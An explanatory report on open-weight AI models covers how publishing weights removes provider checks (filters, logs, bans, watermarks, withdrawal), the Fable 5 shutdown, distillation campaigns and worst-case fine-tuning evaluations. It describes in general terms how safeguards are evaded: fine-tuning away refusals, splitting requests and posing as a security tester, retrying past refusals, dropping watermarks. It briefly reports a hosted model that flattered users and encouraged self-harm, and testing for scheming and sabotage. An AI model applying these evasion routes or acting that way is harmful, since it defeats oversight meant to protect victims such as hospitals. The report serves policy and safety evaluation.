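# Open-weight AI models and the oversight that is lost when weights are published

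## What open weights are and which releases shaped the debate

An open-weight AI model is a model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model with suitable hardware and free software. Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and DeepSeek's R1 are examples. Hosted models, such as the models behind ChatGPT, stay on their provider's computers. People use them through a website, and other software uses them through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model and receiving its answers.

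Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone who has them can study, change and run the model without asking the company, and the company can no longer see or stop what they do.

### Running and fine-tuning a model

A language model turns text into numbers and puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the fixed numbers in these calculations, which produce a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. During training, a computer adjusts the weights in many small steps so that the predictions fit the training text better. Developers give a model's size as its number of parameters, which in practice means its number of weights.

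Size largely determines who can run a model. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026). That is little more than half a byte per weight, so the files are already heavily compressed by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits at a small loss of quality. K3's layers contain 896 groups of weights called experts but activate only 16 of them for each token, so about 104 billion parameters are used at a time, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different experts. No single AI chip can hold K3, so an operator has to spread it over a group of them.

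Once the hardware is in place, running K3 is easy. Moonshot AI's page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lists one command to install a serving program and one to start it. K3 then answers requests on the operator's own machines, in the same format as OpenAI's API. People with less money can run a smaller, less capable model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best model for a single server ten points below the top of a widely used index of model ability, and the best for a single chip twenty-three points below. Among the 1,411 developers in Mozilla's survey, 27% named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge, more than named anything else.

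Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on its own letters so that it writes in the house style. The same procedure can weaken a model's habit of refusing dangerous requests. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training, and some methods leave the original weights unchanged and train only a small add-on. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the second *International AI Safety Report* that gains in ability come increasingly from work after the initial training, and people who hold published weights can do such work too, and many do. Hugging Face (2026) reported that independent developers' share of all downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, with individuals and small groups compressing, adapting and redistributing other people's models. The version someone runs at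 home may therefore come from a stranger rather than the original developer.

### From internal use to open source

A developer can choose how much access to give to a model. It can keep the model for its own staff, or offer it as a hosted product on a website or through an API. It can also sell fine-tuning as a hosted service, so that customers change the model's behaviour without holding the weights. Another option is a gated download, which gives the weights to applicants who identify themselves and accept conditions. Meta distributed its first LLaMA this way in 2023 until the weights leaked. A developer can also post the weights for everybody, or publish the training data and code as well, under a licence that leaves users free. Only this last option is open source in the strict sense. A model can move quickly from one kind of access to another. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* records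 that Moonshot's K3 was a hosted model on 16 July 2026, when the company promised the weights by 27 July. K3 became an open-weight model eleven days after that promise.

"Open weight" and "open source" mean different things, though the press and many companies use them interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, has also written one for AI. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) quotes its four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it. Weights alone provide much of the freedom to modify a model but much less of the freedom to study it, because nobody can work out from the weights what the model was trained on. The definition therefore also requires a description of the training data, and when Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases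 in August 2026, none supplied one. Fuller releases do exist, and Mozilla mentions a national model that a public consortium in Switzerland published with its data and training code.

The other difference is in the licences. Under the Kimi K3 License, a business that sells access to the model and, together with its affiliates, takes in more than $20 million over twelve months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, has to display the name "Kimi K3". Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions. A large cloud company that sells access therefore has to ask permission, so the licence does not grant the first of the four freedoms. The licence's specific conditions protect Moonshot's revenue and name, and it addresses misuse only in a general sentence about complying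 with applicable law.

Willison credits Moonshot for calling K3 "open weight" and not "open source". But the company's press release, as quoted by Fortune (2026) at the launch, used "open-source". Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, also describes the licence as a modified MIT licence, a label that Moonshot had dropped. Foster notes that critics call the loose use of "open source" "open washing" because it gives a release a reputation it has not earned. The narrower term, "open weight", is more useful for questions of oversight. Lambert and Brand (2026) also prefer it in *The ATOM Report*, a statistical study of the field, because they count any model whose weights are on Hugging Face, whatever its licence.

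### What a provider can see and refuse

A company that hosts an AI model controls a checkpoint, a point at which someone can observe an activity and stop it. (Engineers also use the word for a saved copy of a partly trained model.) The company can see who uses the model and for what, which is called visibility, and it can refuse or end a particular person's access, which is called excludability. Publishing the weights removes both for copies run elsewhere, much as a restaurant that prints a recipe in a newspaper cannot see or stop the people who cook it at home. Those who download the weights can run the model, alter it and pass it on, and withdrawing it later does not remove their copies. They still need hardware, though, and anyone serving the model to thousands of people may have to rent computing power from a provider that has some visibility of its own.

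Developers, regulators and legislators who must decide whether to approve a release of weights, attach conditions to it or forbid it need to know how much oversight would remain afterwards and what could replace the oversight that is lost. The possible replacements are tests and safeguards before publication, supervision of developers and the computing power they use for training, checks by the sites and companies that distribute and run the copies, and legal restrictions on the weights themselves.

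### Four releases

Debates about open weights repeatedly focus on a few models. The table gives basic facts about four releases. Its download figures are Hugging Face counts that Lambert and Brand recorded on 23 May 2026.

| Model | Developer | Weights published | Parameters | Licence | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | July 2024 | 405 billion | Meta's own: free commercial use, but companies with over 700 million monthly users need permission | 20.6 million, plus 3.9 million for the chat version |
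| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | 671 billion, 37 billion active | MIT, almost no conditions | 24.8 million |
| gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI (US) | August 2025 | about 120 and 20 billion | Apache 2.0, few conditions | 37.8 and 68.3 million |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | 27 July 2026 | 2.8 trillion, 104 billion active | Moonshot's own, with revenue and user thresholds | published after the count |

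Foster sees the turning point in large models like those Meta and DeepSeek released. Smaller open models had been around for years, many of them from universities or hobbyists, but these companies spent enormous sums on training and then let others have the result. Llama 3.1 405B was Meta's largest model of that generation, but the chat version with 8 billion parameters had 152.4 million downloads by May 2026, about six times as many as both 405B versions together. Lambert and Brand attribute the success of the Llama 3 family to its permissive licence and range of sizes. Meta's models were the basis of 44% of new derivative models (those made by changing a published model) on Hugging Face in August 2024, and 11% by February 2026.

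DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers, moved the centre of the debate to China. Chinese open models had overtaken American ones on a public ranking in December 2024, with DeepSeek's V3, and Lambert and Brand date the shift in usage to the months after V3, R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. In June 2025, V3 and R1 together handled up to 75.6% of the open-model traffic they tracked on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. DeepSeek also used R1 for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, and published the resulting models. One of them, built on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, drew 24.7 million downloads, almost exactly as many as R1 itself. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites R1 as a model that let outsiders do independent safety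 work close to the frontier.

OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 in 2019 out of concern about misuse, and its later flagship models were hosted. It returned to publishing language model weights with gpt-oss. The larger version, gpt-oss-120b, has six times the downloads of the next most popular model in its size class. Casper and colleagues contrast gpt-oss with GPT-4o, a hosted model that OpenAI updated in April 2025. Outside evaluators found that the updated version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

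When Moonshot released Kimi K3, it was the largest open-weight model yet. It finished close behind the best closed models on many tests and set off a debate in Washington about a ban. On the day the weights came out, Willison counted seven providers offering K3 through OpenRouter, most of them at the same price as Moonshot. Customers could therefore use K3 that day without being Moonshot's customers. Moonshot may still have kept track of its commercial users, since it certifies partners and some of the seven providers may have had agreements with it. Lambert and Brand counted 11.7 million downloads of K3's predecessor, K2.5, by May 2026.

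### Who leads among open-weight developers

Alibaba leads in downloads by a wide margin. Its Qwen models drew about 2.045 billion downloads on Hugging Face in 2026 up to the platform's August report, against 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a notice from China's trade-promotion council, CCPIT. Alibaba claims more than 3 billion downloads. Fortune (2026) describes that number as a six-month total, while the trade council describes it as a cumulative total across all platforms, including the Chinese site ModelScope, so it is best not to compare it with other companies' Hugging Face counts. Alibaba also claims over 300,000 derivative models, while Hugging Face's report of 30 November gives just over 170,000, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026).

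Download counts are a poor measure of use. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, as Lambert and Brand explain, so an automated test that fetches a small model each night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a company that fetches a large model once and serves it to millions of people adds one. This is one reason small models dominate the totals. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an account of Hugging Face's summer report, models below 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads where the size is known, and models above 100 billion account for 1%. A developer can therefore learn very little from the public count about who runs a published model or how much it is used.

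Traffic on OpenRouter comes closer to measuring real use, though it covers only requests that pass through that service. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten models with the most traffic there in August 2026 were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, compete mainly through large models, while Alibaba publishes models of every size. Among American developers, the chip companies Nvidia and AMD have overtaken Meta and Google, releasing more new models in 2026 than any others, many of them tuned to their own chips. Nvidia has trained large models from scratch, as has the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, whose Inkling has 952 billion parameters. But most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations published in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese ones.

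## Which checks a provider loses when it publishes the weights

A provider that hosts a model can find or stop an abusive user in at least nine ways. It can act before the user sends a request, while the model answers, or weeks afterwards, because every request has to reach a computer the provider controls.

The table lists the nine checks roughly in the order a user would meet them. The fourth column describes a copy that the user runs on hardware they choose. The last column describes an inference provider, a company that runs the published model for paying customers.

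| Check | What the provider can see or refuse | When it acts | On a copy the user runs | At an inference provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Who opens an account; it can turn people away | Before the first request | Gone: a public download needs no account with the developer | Possible for its own customers |
| Rate limit | How much an account uses; it can refuse requests above a quota | During use | Gone: only the hardware limits the pace | Possible for each account |
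| Input and output filters | Dangerous requests and answers; it can block both | During each exchange | The user can delete them | Possible, with filters of its choice |
| Marking of generated content | Whether a text probably came from the model; it refuses nothing | While the model writes | The user can leave it out | Possible, with its own key |
| Usage log | Who asked for what, and when | Records during use, helps later | The developer receives nothing | Possible for its own customers |
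| Incident investigation | How an abuse worked and which accounts took part | After a warning sign | The developer has no records to examine | Possible within its own records |
| Account ban | Ends one person's access | After detection | There is no account to close | Possible, but the user can go to another host |
| Safeguard update | Closes a newly found gap for every user | After someone finds the gap | The user can ignore it | Each host decides for itself |
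| Withdrawal of the model | Ends everyone's access | At any time | The copy keeps working | Each host can end only its own service |

### Checks before and during an answer

An identity check can be as light as an email address and a payment card, or as strict as a passport scan. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites the identity verification policy of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, as an example. Later measures depend on this check, since a ban achieves little if the same person can return under another name. The provider can also sort users only by facts it has collected. A gated download of weights collects names from the people who apply, but not from anyone they pass the files to.

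Rate limits cap the number of requests an account can send in a given time. Companies use them largely to share out scarce computing power. For example, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic let subscribers use up to half of their weekly allowance on its new Fable 5 model in early July. Rate limits also slow down anyone who needs thousands of attempts to find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards.

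Much of the refusing is done by filters that run alongside the main model. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor an exchange as it happens and stop the main model from responding when the request or the answer looks dangerous. The company deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, so a user who finds a small gap in the filters usually gets answers only to requests within this safety margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and many users complained that the safeguards were too broad.

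A developer can publish filters along with the weights. Casper and colleagues think this can be very valuable, but they add that anyone who has the model can trivially disable the filters. A filter is a separate program, and the model works just as well without it. Every copy of the weights does include the refusals that the developer trained into them, but users can remove those too with some further training.

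Marking generated content works differently, because it helps other people trace a text's origin but does not stop anyone from producing the text. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains the method. A language model often has several equally suitable next words, and the software normally picks one using a random number. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice instead. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can test whether the word choices in a passage fit it and estimate how likely it is that Claude wrote the passage. Since August 2026, the EU has required AI providers that serve its market to mark generated content.

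The software that picks the model's words adds the watermark, so a person who runs a downloaded model can pick words with ordinary random numbers instead and get unmarked text. This makes it harder for an editor to tell whether a machine wrote a letter. The provider loses less, because Anthropic's watermark carries no information about the user and so would not help identify an abuser. The watermark is also faint in short texts and in computer code, where often only one word is right, and a complete rewrite removes it.

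### Checks that act later

Some abuse is visible only across many requests, so a provider needs records to detect it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required 30-day retention of customer data so that it could study jailbreaks and block them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) admits that this policy has real drawbacks for its relations with customers. An investigator with such records can start from one bad exchange, search for others like it and look for accounts that behave alike. The provider can then ban the accounts and change the filter so that the same trick fails for everyone else.

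No such records reach the provider when a model runs outside its service. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, add that people repeatedly modify, rename and upload models, and that each step makes it harder to say who is responsible for the result. An investigator who finds a harmful model in use may therefore struggle even to establish which release it came from.

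When a provider updates the safeguards on a hosted model, the change reaches every user at once, whether or not they want it. OpenAI did this in 2025 when it returned GPT-4o to an earlier version. The developer of an open-weight model can only post a corrected version and ask people to switch. Many will, but anyone whose misuse prompted the correction has good reason to keep the old version.

Of all the checks a provider loses by publishing the weights, it loses the ability to withdraw the model most completely, though Casper and colleagues point out that a company can still make a published model much less accessible by ceasing to serve it. How much this achieves depends partly on the model's size. Few people can run a model as large as Kimi K3 on their own equipment, so most users would lose access if every host stopped offering it. A small model can run on a laptop, so anyone who had downloaded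 it could keep using it.

A company that is unsure whether to publish a model's weights can keep the model hosted and publish them later, but once it publishes them, it cannot take them back, whatever it learns afterward. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" for models with dangerous capabilities. AISI also counts permanence among the benefits, because companies can build on published weights knowing that no provider can change or discontinue them.

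### What another host could still do

Toh and Jain write that a developer loses each check only "with respect to that copy". It can still host the same model itself with all nine checks in place, as Moonshot does with K3. But the users who stay with the developer's service will mostly be people who don't mind its checks, because anyone who does can use the same model elsewhere.

Some users will go to an inference provider, which could run seven of the nine checks on its own customers. It can ask for identification, limit use, filter content, mark outputs, keep logs, investigate and ban. It can also tighten its filters or stop offering the model, but these decisions affect only its own service. AISI likewise writes that monitoring, classifiers and user bans "cannot be universally applied" once the weights are public.

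Several hosts oversee users less effectively than a single host would, even if each is careful. If one of K3's hosts bans a user, that person can open an account with another, which has no record of what the first host saw. Hosts could share such records, but privacy law and their contracts with business customers often restrict this. Each host also has a commercial reason to ask users fewer questions than its competitors do.

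### The same abusive user on a hosted and a downloaded model

Suppose a man wants to break into a hospital's computer network. He can program a little and has a copy of the hospital's booking software. He wants a model to find a flaw in the software and write code to exploit it.

On a hosted model, his attempt might go like this:

1. He opens an account with a new email address and a stolen card. The identity check is light, and he passes it.
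2. He asks for attack code. The filter blocks the request, and the log now ties it to his account.
3. He claims to be the hospital's security tester, then splits the job into harmless-looking parts. The rate limit interrupts him twice. On the second evening one version gets through, and the model names a weak point in the software.
4. A program that searches past conversations for suspicious patterns picks out his long run of blocked requests. An employee reads the exchange and closes the account. If the log contains the hospital's name, the provider can warn it.
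5. The provider trains its filter on the wording that worked. The man returns with another card, but his method now fails, and his new attempts resemble ones the provider has already seen.

A user who downloads a model needs no account with its developer. The downloaded version may be one from which someone else has already removed the refusals. A small model runs on the user's own graphics card. For a very large one, the user has to rent a group of chips, and the rental company at least learns who is paying. No filter screens the user's requests, and if the model refuses, the user can ask again. When AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused hacking tasks, but a few repeated attempts were enough to get past the refusals.

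The only record of the attacker's work is on machines he controls. He can let the model run all night and use the same set-up against the next hospital. The developer may hear about the attack from the police or a newspaper, or may never hear about it. If the developer then publishes a safer version, the attacker's copy still works as before.

The hosted checks slowed the man's first success but did not prevent it. They also gave the provider a chance to warn the victim and made a second success harder. Making a second success harder is a large part of the protection against crimes that are profitable only when repeated, such as fraud or most hacking. It helps much less against someone who needs a single answer.

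### The shutdown of June 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic had to use the last check in the table on its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It had released both on 9 June, built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. A host can give different people different versions of one model in this way because nobody outside the company has the weights.

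*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that on 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to export either model to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known US use of export control powers of this kind.

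The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and took effect immediately. It covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers, while its other models stayed available. Anthropic said it was recalling a product it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

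Anthropic believed the order was a response to a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify flaws in software and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026), a Reuters report, instead attributes the order to officials' fear that military intelligence users in China and other countries could deploy the models. Both explanations could be true, since a jailbreak is more worrying if a hostile government can use it.

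On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. On 30 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick also confirmed the change on X, as Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 was available again on 1 July.

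A host can therefore withdraw a model within hours, restore it to selected users first and repair it in the meantime. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, people would have had three days to download them before the letter came. The company could have stopped its own service and asked download sites to remove the files, but a copy in another country would have kept working without the new classifier.

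The episode also showed how blunt the control can be. The government wanted to exclude foreign nationals, but Anthropic had never collected the information needed to identify them, so American customers lost access as well. The new classifier, added as a fix, also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a widely used product. It said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law. Customers who lost access to the model on a Friday evening may well have considered open-weight models instead.

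### Whether hosted checks are too weak to matter

One objection is that a developer gives up little by publishing the weights if hosted checks catch little. The best evidence for this comes from Anthropic. In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June 2026 and seen by Reuters, the company accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab of distilling Claude. The alleged campaign involved almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Freifeld. Anthropic called it the largest known attack of its kind on the company.

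The campaign averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day but only about 26 per account, which helps explain how it could last six weeks. A busy programmer can easily send that many in a day, so a limit on each account would hardly have hindered the campaign. Filters for dangerous content would not have helped much either if the questions were about ordinary coding and reasoning, as Anthropic said they mostly were in earlier campaigns.

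In February Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since acknowledged that a provider can often identify such accounts only after much of the distillation is done, according to TNW's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026).

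These are one company's accusations against its competitors, and the public has not seen the logs behind them. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. Responding to a similar accusation about Moonshot's K3, China's Ministry of Commerce flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. But the objection does not depend on who was behind the accounts. If Anthropic's count is even roughly right, tens of thousands of false customers got past its identity checks.

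Other providers also have trouble seeing what their users do. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-4 from the US standards agency NIST, describes their difficulties, drawing on three workshops in 2025 and 87 papers. Workshop participants said that many organisations do not look for violations of their terms of service at all. Logs are scattered over many machines, qualified staff are hard to find, and thorough monitoring is expensive. One participant said it was unclear what the plan was when somebody noticed an anomaly.

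Even a complete log does not show what a user intends. Rao and colleagues cite the developers of Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations, who concede that it cannot definitively determine the intention behind a request. A question about a flaw in hospital software looks the same whether a thief or the hospital's own technician asks it. When another company builds an application on the model, the developer often does not know how people use the model unless that company monitors use and shares what it learns, which its privacy promises may forbid.

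NIST's evidence consists of published papers and discussion notes, so it shows that practitioners know about these problems but does not measure how much abuse goes unnoticed. The participants did not conclude that hosting is irrelevant, and one called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

The answer to this objection is that a provider can repair a leaky check as long as the check still exists. After the Amazon jailbreak, Anthropic had a working countermeasure within 18 days of a government order, and it applied to every user of Fable 5. Researchers from the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. The company does not expect to stop every jailbreak, so it tries to make them narrow or hard to find and monitors for those that succeed. It has also invited security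 researchers to report new ones. Such a report leads to a fix when the model is hosted, but when the weights are published it may mainly help attackers, because the flaw remains in every copy that people do not update.

The 99% figure, however, applies to one known technique and can't be extended to new ones. The distillation campaigns are a less encouraging example. Anthropic knew about the problem in February, and the campaign it reported in June was larger than the three earlier ones combined. Such a leak can also be permanent, because nobody can take back 28.8 million answers. If a developer trains a model on them and publishes that model's weights, the provider loses control of some of the hosted model's abilities without having chosen to release them.

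So the reply holds for a provider that looks for abuse and acts on what it finds. A release committee should compare publication with the hosted service the company would actually run, since a company that keeps no logs and employs no reviewers would lose far less oversight by publishing than Anthropic would. The committee can ask how long the company keeps its records, how many days usually pass between abuse and a ban, and whether the company can distinguish between individual users of a business customer's application.

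## Testing the model as others could change it

A developer that tests only the version it plans to publish can badly underestimate the risk, because anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested the larger model on questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. With its safeguards intact, the model scored zero because it refused to answer. A version that OpenAI had deliberately made more dangerous scored higher than human experts, who scored about 20% (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

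They note that developers of other open models had judged possible harm by how often the released version refused unsafe requests. That figure is still useful to a company that wants to build a customer-service chatbot on the model. For a release decision, though, the evaluator has to estimate how harmful a capable outsider could make the model by modifying its weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include malicious fine-tuning.

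### How fine-tuning weakens safeguards

Toh and Jain estimate from earlier experiments that removing a model's refusals costs a few hundred dollars in computing. Doing so need not make the model less capable. OpenAI's non-refusing version of gpt-oss complied with nearly all unsafe requests and kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Most people who want such a version do not have to make one. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without refusals appeared after its release, and that Hugging Face hosts thousands of such versions of advanced open models.

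Customers of a hosted fine-tuning service can try to train the refusals out too, but as Toh and Jain point out, the provider can detect the attempt and stop it.

Safeguards can also erode unintentionally. A software company might fine-tune a model on its own code and find that it answers dangerous requests more readily. Fine-tuning does little to preserve the earlier safety training if none of the new examples involves a refusal. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a study of this erosion in small models, treats it as a supply-chain risk because organisations download fine-tuned models from public sites and reuse them without repeating the original safety training. It covers nine models from the Llama 3.2 1B family and five from the Qwen3 1.7B family, some made for ordinary tasks such as coding and others deliberately unsafe. The researchers favoured well-documented models, so the sample does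 not show how common the problem is across Hugging Face, and much larger models may behave differently.

A safety test therefore applies only to the exact weights tested. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a standard safety card, which anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes a model would have to update with new test results. But Toh and Jain see no mechanism for testing derivative models before people use them. Casper and colleagues add that tests involving deliberate modification take too much computing power to run easily on thousands of models. The original developer's assessment may be the only thorough one for a whole family of models, so it has to anticipate how others might change the model.

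### From harm areas to outside testers

In choosing what a worst-case evaluation will cover, developers usually concentrate on areas where a capable model could contribute to severe harm, above all hacking and biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, also covers AI systems that improve themselves. The company left self-improvement out of its worst-case study of gpt-oss because it judged the model far from a high level of capability in that area and thought fine-tuning unlikely to change that. A committee should ask why each area was left out, because dangers there could go unnoticed if nobody tests for them.

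The evaluator then decides what kind of attacker to assume. Zhang describes a potential attacker by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Developers routinely leave these assumptions vague or unstated, which makes their results hard to compare. Zhang recommends fixing the profile before the test, as medical researchers fix their analysis plan before a trial. Otherwise a developer that dislikes a result could decide afterwards that the attacker was unrealistic. The attacker's budget makes a large difference, because an amateur can download a model with its refusals removed, but training a model to be much better at biology takes money, data and skilled staff.

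Next, the evaluator needs a version of the model that does not refuse, because otherwise a low score could mean either that the model lacks an ability or that it would not answer. If the modelled attacker would have the resources, the evaluator also trains this version further in the area of harm being tested. The result is more dangerous than the model under review, so the developer has to guard it. OpenAI did not release the weights of its modified models and published only an outline of its methods.

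A score means little unless the evaluator compares it with the scores of human experts, other open-weight models and the best hosted models. The open-weight models' scores show what capabilities anyone can already download, though they don't establish whether another release is justified. The hosted models' scores suggest what an attacker might obtain through jailbreaks.

People outside the company should also test the model or review the developer's tests. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) groups what they need into access to the model, information about it, and time. Even skilled testers can't estimate the worst case if they can only send prompts to the finished version. They need the non-refusing version, or permission and time to make their own.

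### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further. To simulate this attacker, the researchers trained a nearly finished gpt-oss-120b using OpenAI's most effective internal methods.

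For biology, OpenAI's researchers produced a version of the model that did not refuse requests, trained it on specialist questions and gave it practice in searching the web. They compared it with three open models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) and with a non-refusing version of OpenAI's hosted model o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

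| Biology test | Task | Expert baseline | Result of the fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how that is hard to find in writing | 80% | One point above o3, about level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find the error in a laboratory procedure | 54% | Below the experts and o3, slightly above R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3, about level with the three open models |
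| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in procedures that specialists wrote down from their own laboratory work | Set by 12 specialists | Below o3, clearly above the three open models |

OpenAI also ran four tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than R1-0528 with a web browser. Much of its gain over the original gpt-oss came from no longer refusing requests and from using the browser better.

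In cybersecurity the extra training achieved very little. The researchers used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. On professional-level challenges held out of the training, the model improved only within the margin of error, and it stayed below o3 on every test. In five simulated computer networks, no model succeeded without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals could not uncover any hidden ability. It mostly failed for more general reasons, such as misjudging time limits or dropping a promising approach too early.

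Repeated attempts could make up for some of this. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges if given 367 attempts at each. An attacker searching public code for flaws on a private machine can tolerate that many failures, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a hospital's network probably cannot.

The study concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models but did not significantly advance them, and that its hacking abilities were well below High. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The researchers had not fine-tuned the other open models in the same way, and they acknowledge that they therefore underestimated what an attacker could make of those models. The lead they measured for gpt-oss was thus, if anything, too large, and the study did not establish the worst case for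 R1 or Kimi K2, whose weights were already public.

Outside reviewers, including the evaluation nonprofit METR, had commented on the plans. METR made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR (2025) judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent ones. One of these was a request for extra checks on ProtocolQA. In the results METR reviewed, this was the only one of four biology tests on which the model had not beaten the baseline, so the conclusion that the model was below High depended heavily on it. OpenAI listed the recommendations it had and had not adopted in the model card, the document that accompanies a release, so a regulator can judge whether the omissions matter.

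### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab followed a similar procedure for Inkling, published on 15 July 2026, and for Inkling-Small, published two weeks later. The lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* starts from the premise that developers cannot treat refusals as "a durable safeguard" once the weights are public.

The company first ran its own tests. Some measured what the models knew about weapons and hacking and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. Others covered harmful requests more broadly, including requests to act through software tools, and a multimodal set used text, images and audio in 17 languages. It also gave four outside organisations early access:

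- Scale AI looked for general misuse that broke the company's rules for the model.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including on suicide, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research looked for behaviour that could lead to a loss of human control, such as scheming and sabotage.

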